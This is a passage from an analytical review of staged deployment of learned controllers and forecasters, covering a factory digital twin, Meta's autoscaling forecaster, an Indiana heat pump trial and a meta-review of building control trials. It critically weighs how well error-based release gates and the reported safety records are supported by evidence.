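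Measured error helps decide which model goes into service here. The software scores several versions of the predictive model on production runs kept out of training, and the best-scoring version must pass a test before the software trains any control policy on it. If two attempts fail, the factory uses an ordinary PID controller. That controller also always runs in parallel, and takes over if the learned policy is unavailable or proposes a setting outside its range, or if an operator overrides the policy.

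The score for the predictive model has three parts:

| Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Whether predicted and actual values rank in the same order | 50% |
| Typical size of the error, based on the median | 30% |
| Whether the model predicts the direction of change | 20% |

The company chose the median because factory sensors often produce stray readings. But the errors in the worst 5 per cent of hours could double without changing the median. A model that always predicted 10 units too low would also get full marks on the first and third parts, which make up 70 per cent of the score.

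A second score decides which control policy to use. Half of its weight is a penalty, which the company calls an operator-trust gate, for settings that differ from the operators' usual ones. When the company removed this penalty in a six-month trial at one factory, operators overrode 23 per cent of the policies, even though all of them had met the accuracy and stability thresholds.

The trial covered only 15 policies, and 23 per cent of 15 is not a whole number. If operators overrode three or four of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 55 per cent. The paper gives no comparable rate with the penalty in place, so the size of the penalty's benefit is unknown. The result does show that accuracy was not enough to win the operators' acceptance. The penalty also limits what can be learned, because a policy that stays close to the usual settings produces little evidence about any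 others.

The headline result is a 28 to 45 per cent improvement in process stability over a simulated "uncontrolled" process. Compared with a well-tuned PID controller, the improvement was 10 to 25 per cent. The company measured stability by the capability index, which is the distance from the process average to the nearest limit, divided by three standard deviations. The PID controller already scored 3.05, so the nearest limit was on average more than nine standard deviations away. The process would therefore rarely have come close enough to a limit to test how the learned policy behaves there.

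The paper reports no safety incidents attributed to the learned models, but it does not define an incident or give the number of operating hours. All its authors work for Liveline, which paid for the study, and they acknowledge that the figures come from internal dashboards without an outside audit.

The company's three years without an incident also cover many different models. Each product was retrained an average of 3.2 times per quarter, and 78 per cent of the retrained models passed their tests, so a product got a new model about every five weeks. The record is good evidence about the overall system, including its PID fallback, but any one model was in use for only a few weeks.

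### Releasing a forecaster to web servers

At Meta, errors in shadow mode did influence the release. *Online Prediction System for Proactive Autoscaling* (Gao, Poghosyan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that forecasts demand for computing services half an hour ahead. An autoscaler, which adds and removes servers as demand changes, then prepares for the forecast plus a safety margin. As in Besanson's token forecaster, the margin is a multiple of σ, the standard deviation of the model's errors, and engineers choose the multiple for each service. But σ here comes from the data used to fit the model, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

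For the company's web service, the new forecaster ran in shadow mode for two weeks while engineers compared it daily with the old one. After it showed consistent improvements, they gave it 10 per cent of the traffic, then 50, then 100. Gao and colleagues report that the web service then needed 3.6 per cent fewer resources, a saving of 18,000 to 19,000 servers. Across its services, the company introduced the software to less critical ones before more critical ones.

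This is the closest of these deployments to an error gate, but the forecaster had to beat its predecessor rather than a fixed threshold. Each step also gave it more traffic, whereas each stage in the data hall gives the controller a wider range of actions. A rollout by share of traffic limits how many users a bad forecast can affect, but not how bad the forecast can be.

The forecaster reacted quickly to falling demand and sometimes removed too many servers in quiet periods, which risked a shortage when demand returned. After the release, engineers smoothed the forecasts and limited each reduction to about 5 per cent of the servers. The software sometimes takes three half-hour cycles to adapt to a change, and in that time it can now remove at most about 14 per cent of the servers. The limit applies only to reductions, where an error can cause an outage.

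Experience with the system led the engineers to tighten a limit. They also set up alerts for rising MAPE, more frequent underprediction and outdated models.

The engineers gave the model information about servers being emptied for maintenance, which improved forecasts for some services but led to more underestimates for others. Gao and colleagues now recommend testing every change separately on different kinds of service.

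The published accuracy figures come from a much smaller test than the rollout. The current version reduced MAPE from 8.21 to 6.68 per cent on nine services. Each service supplied four days of data, with the last fifth kept for testing, so the result comes from about 350 half-hour forecasts. In normal operation, too, the model trains on only the latest four days. It can adapt to a new pattern within an hour or so, but its training data will not include an emergency that happened a month ago.

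The team reports that underestimates were rarer and smaller than under the old system, but gives no figures. The software has been in use for years and makes more than 900,000 predictions an hour, so Meta probably has enough data to measure rare failures well.

### One house, two controllers

The most detailed account of problems comes from one house in Indiana. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested two heat pump controllers while people were living there. One used model predictive control, with a model that engineers built and tuned by hand. The other used reinforcement learning, which fitted its model automatically and kept learning while it ran.

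The team trained the second controller on a month of records and validated it on another two weeks. They had it imitate the existing controller so that its first actions would be safe. The second controller then ran the heating from 23 January to 23 February 2025.

The team chose a model with a validation error of 0.64 °C, although others had lower errors. They chose it partly because several of the more accurate models greatly underestimated how much a simulated hour of full heating would warm the house, and partly because it imitated the old controller best. A gate based only on validation error would have released a model that mispredicted the effect of its own actions. Operators of other plants could easily copy the test, which needs only a simulated hour.

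The model still went wrong after release. As it learned, its estimate of the sun's effect became negative, as if sunshine cooled the house. It nevertheless saved energy:

| Measure | Reinforcement learning | Model predictive control |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved at the same outdoor temperature | 22% | 20% |
| Energy saved at the same difference between indoors and outdoors | 7.3% | 12.7% |

Much of the first saving came from keeping the house cooler. The comparison controller targeted a constant 21 °C, and the new ones 20 °C by day and 18 °C at night. After adjusting for indoor temperature, the 95 per cent interval for reinforcement learning ran from a 1 per cent loss to a saving of about 15 per cent. The two controllers also ran in different winters, with 23 usable days each.

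The occupants reported discomfort three times during the month, once on the second day, when the controller was still adapting. Failures in outside software and measuring equipment interrupted the controller five times, for about seven days in total. Some commands never reached the thermostat, and a controller trained on such records will learn the wrong effects for its actions.

The team excluded days with communication problems from the energy analysis. That is reasonable when estimating savings, but a gate should count those days, just as the bank rules count missing data.

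### How good are building trials in general?

The Indiana trial was longer and more careful than many others. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 papers describing 206 tests in real buildings. They judged that 71 per cent of the papers used methods that could give unreliable estimates of savings. Only 9 per cent gave confidence intervals.

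The choice of method made a large difference. These are average energy savings in commercial buildings, with longer tests given more weight:

| More reliable method | Saving | Less reliable method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with measured energy use | 17% | Comparison with a simulation | 23% |
| Control of the whole building | 13% | Control of part of it | 27% |
| Test of at least seven days | 15% | Shorter test | 41% |

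The last figure comes from only four tests, but Khabbazi and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A new controller can let the building cool and use heat already stored in the walls. If the test ends after a few days, the old controller has to replace that heat, but the saving is attributed to the new one. When a controller manages only some of the rooms, heat from neighbouring rooms can likewise exaggerate its savings.

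A simulation's prediction error distorts comparisons with it. Khabbazi and colleagues note that this error is often about as large as the 10 to 20 per cent that advanced control usually saves. They add that researchers tune these simulations by hand and may unconsciously favour their own controller. After removing the less reliable tests, Khabbazi and colleagues put the average cost saving at 16 per cent in homes and 13 per cent in commercial buildings.

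The review is about savings, but its figures also show that these trials can reveal little about safety. Of the 198 tests with a known length, 82 lasted less than a week and only 59 lasted a month or more. At most 20 of the 206 tests covered both heating and cooling. Most of the controllers were therefore never tested through a change of season or an unusual heat wave.

### How far the evidence goes

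The next table compares the main deployments on the points that matter for a staged release.

| Deployment | What decided the release | Time under live control | Source of the safety record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's direct control (Gamble and Gao) | Operators' workload | Months at the time of the report | Developer |
| Two chilled-water plants (Luo and colleagues) | A plan to alternate days | About 45 days at each site | Developers and their industrial partner |
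| DCVerse (Zhang and colleagues) | Results in simulation | None reported | Simulation only |
| Car-parts factories (*Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*) | Accuracy, stability and closeness to operators' habits | Since 2023 | Developer |
| Web servers (Gao and colleagues) | Two weeks of better forecasts than the old model | Years | Developer |
| House in Indiana (Mulayim and colleagues) | Imitation of the old controller and a check on the heating's effect | One month | University-led team |

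Prediction error played some part in the last three releases, but always alongside another test, which overrode it in the house. The engineers who knew these systems best did not treat a low average error as sufficient. This is only weak evidence against releasing control based on error alone, because none of them tried that and found that it failed.

The absence of reported accidents is encouraging but hard to interpret. Most of the reports come from the companies that built the systems, which have little reason to publish failed trials. The reports also lack the information an engineer would need to calculate an upper limit on the accident rate, such as operating hours, the definition of an incident and how often the fallback controller took over. Without a count of heat waves, equipment failures and other rare conditions, readers cannot tell whether the controllers handled them well or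 never encountered them.

None of these studies compares error-gated release with a fixed schedule or with limits that never change. Cao and colleagues handed over control on a schedule, but their trials were mostly in simulation and had no error gate for comparison. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether an error gate prevents more harm than waiting three months, or whether either is worth the risk compared with keeping the original limits.

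A trial of that kind would be difficult in data halls because overheating is rare. If 10 per cent of halls released on a fixed schedule would overheat within a year, and an error gate would halve that share, researchers would need about 430 halls in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. About 95 halls per group would be enough if they counted near misses instead and the gate reduced the share of halls with at least one from 60 to 40 per cent.

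Testing would be easier to start in computing services. Meta's web service has more than 500 workloads, each with its own pattern of traffic. Engineers could randomly assign the workloads to three groups, where the limits on the model's control loosen as its validation error falls, loosen on a fixed schedule, or stay the same. They could then count how often each group ran short of servers.
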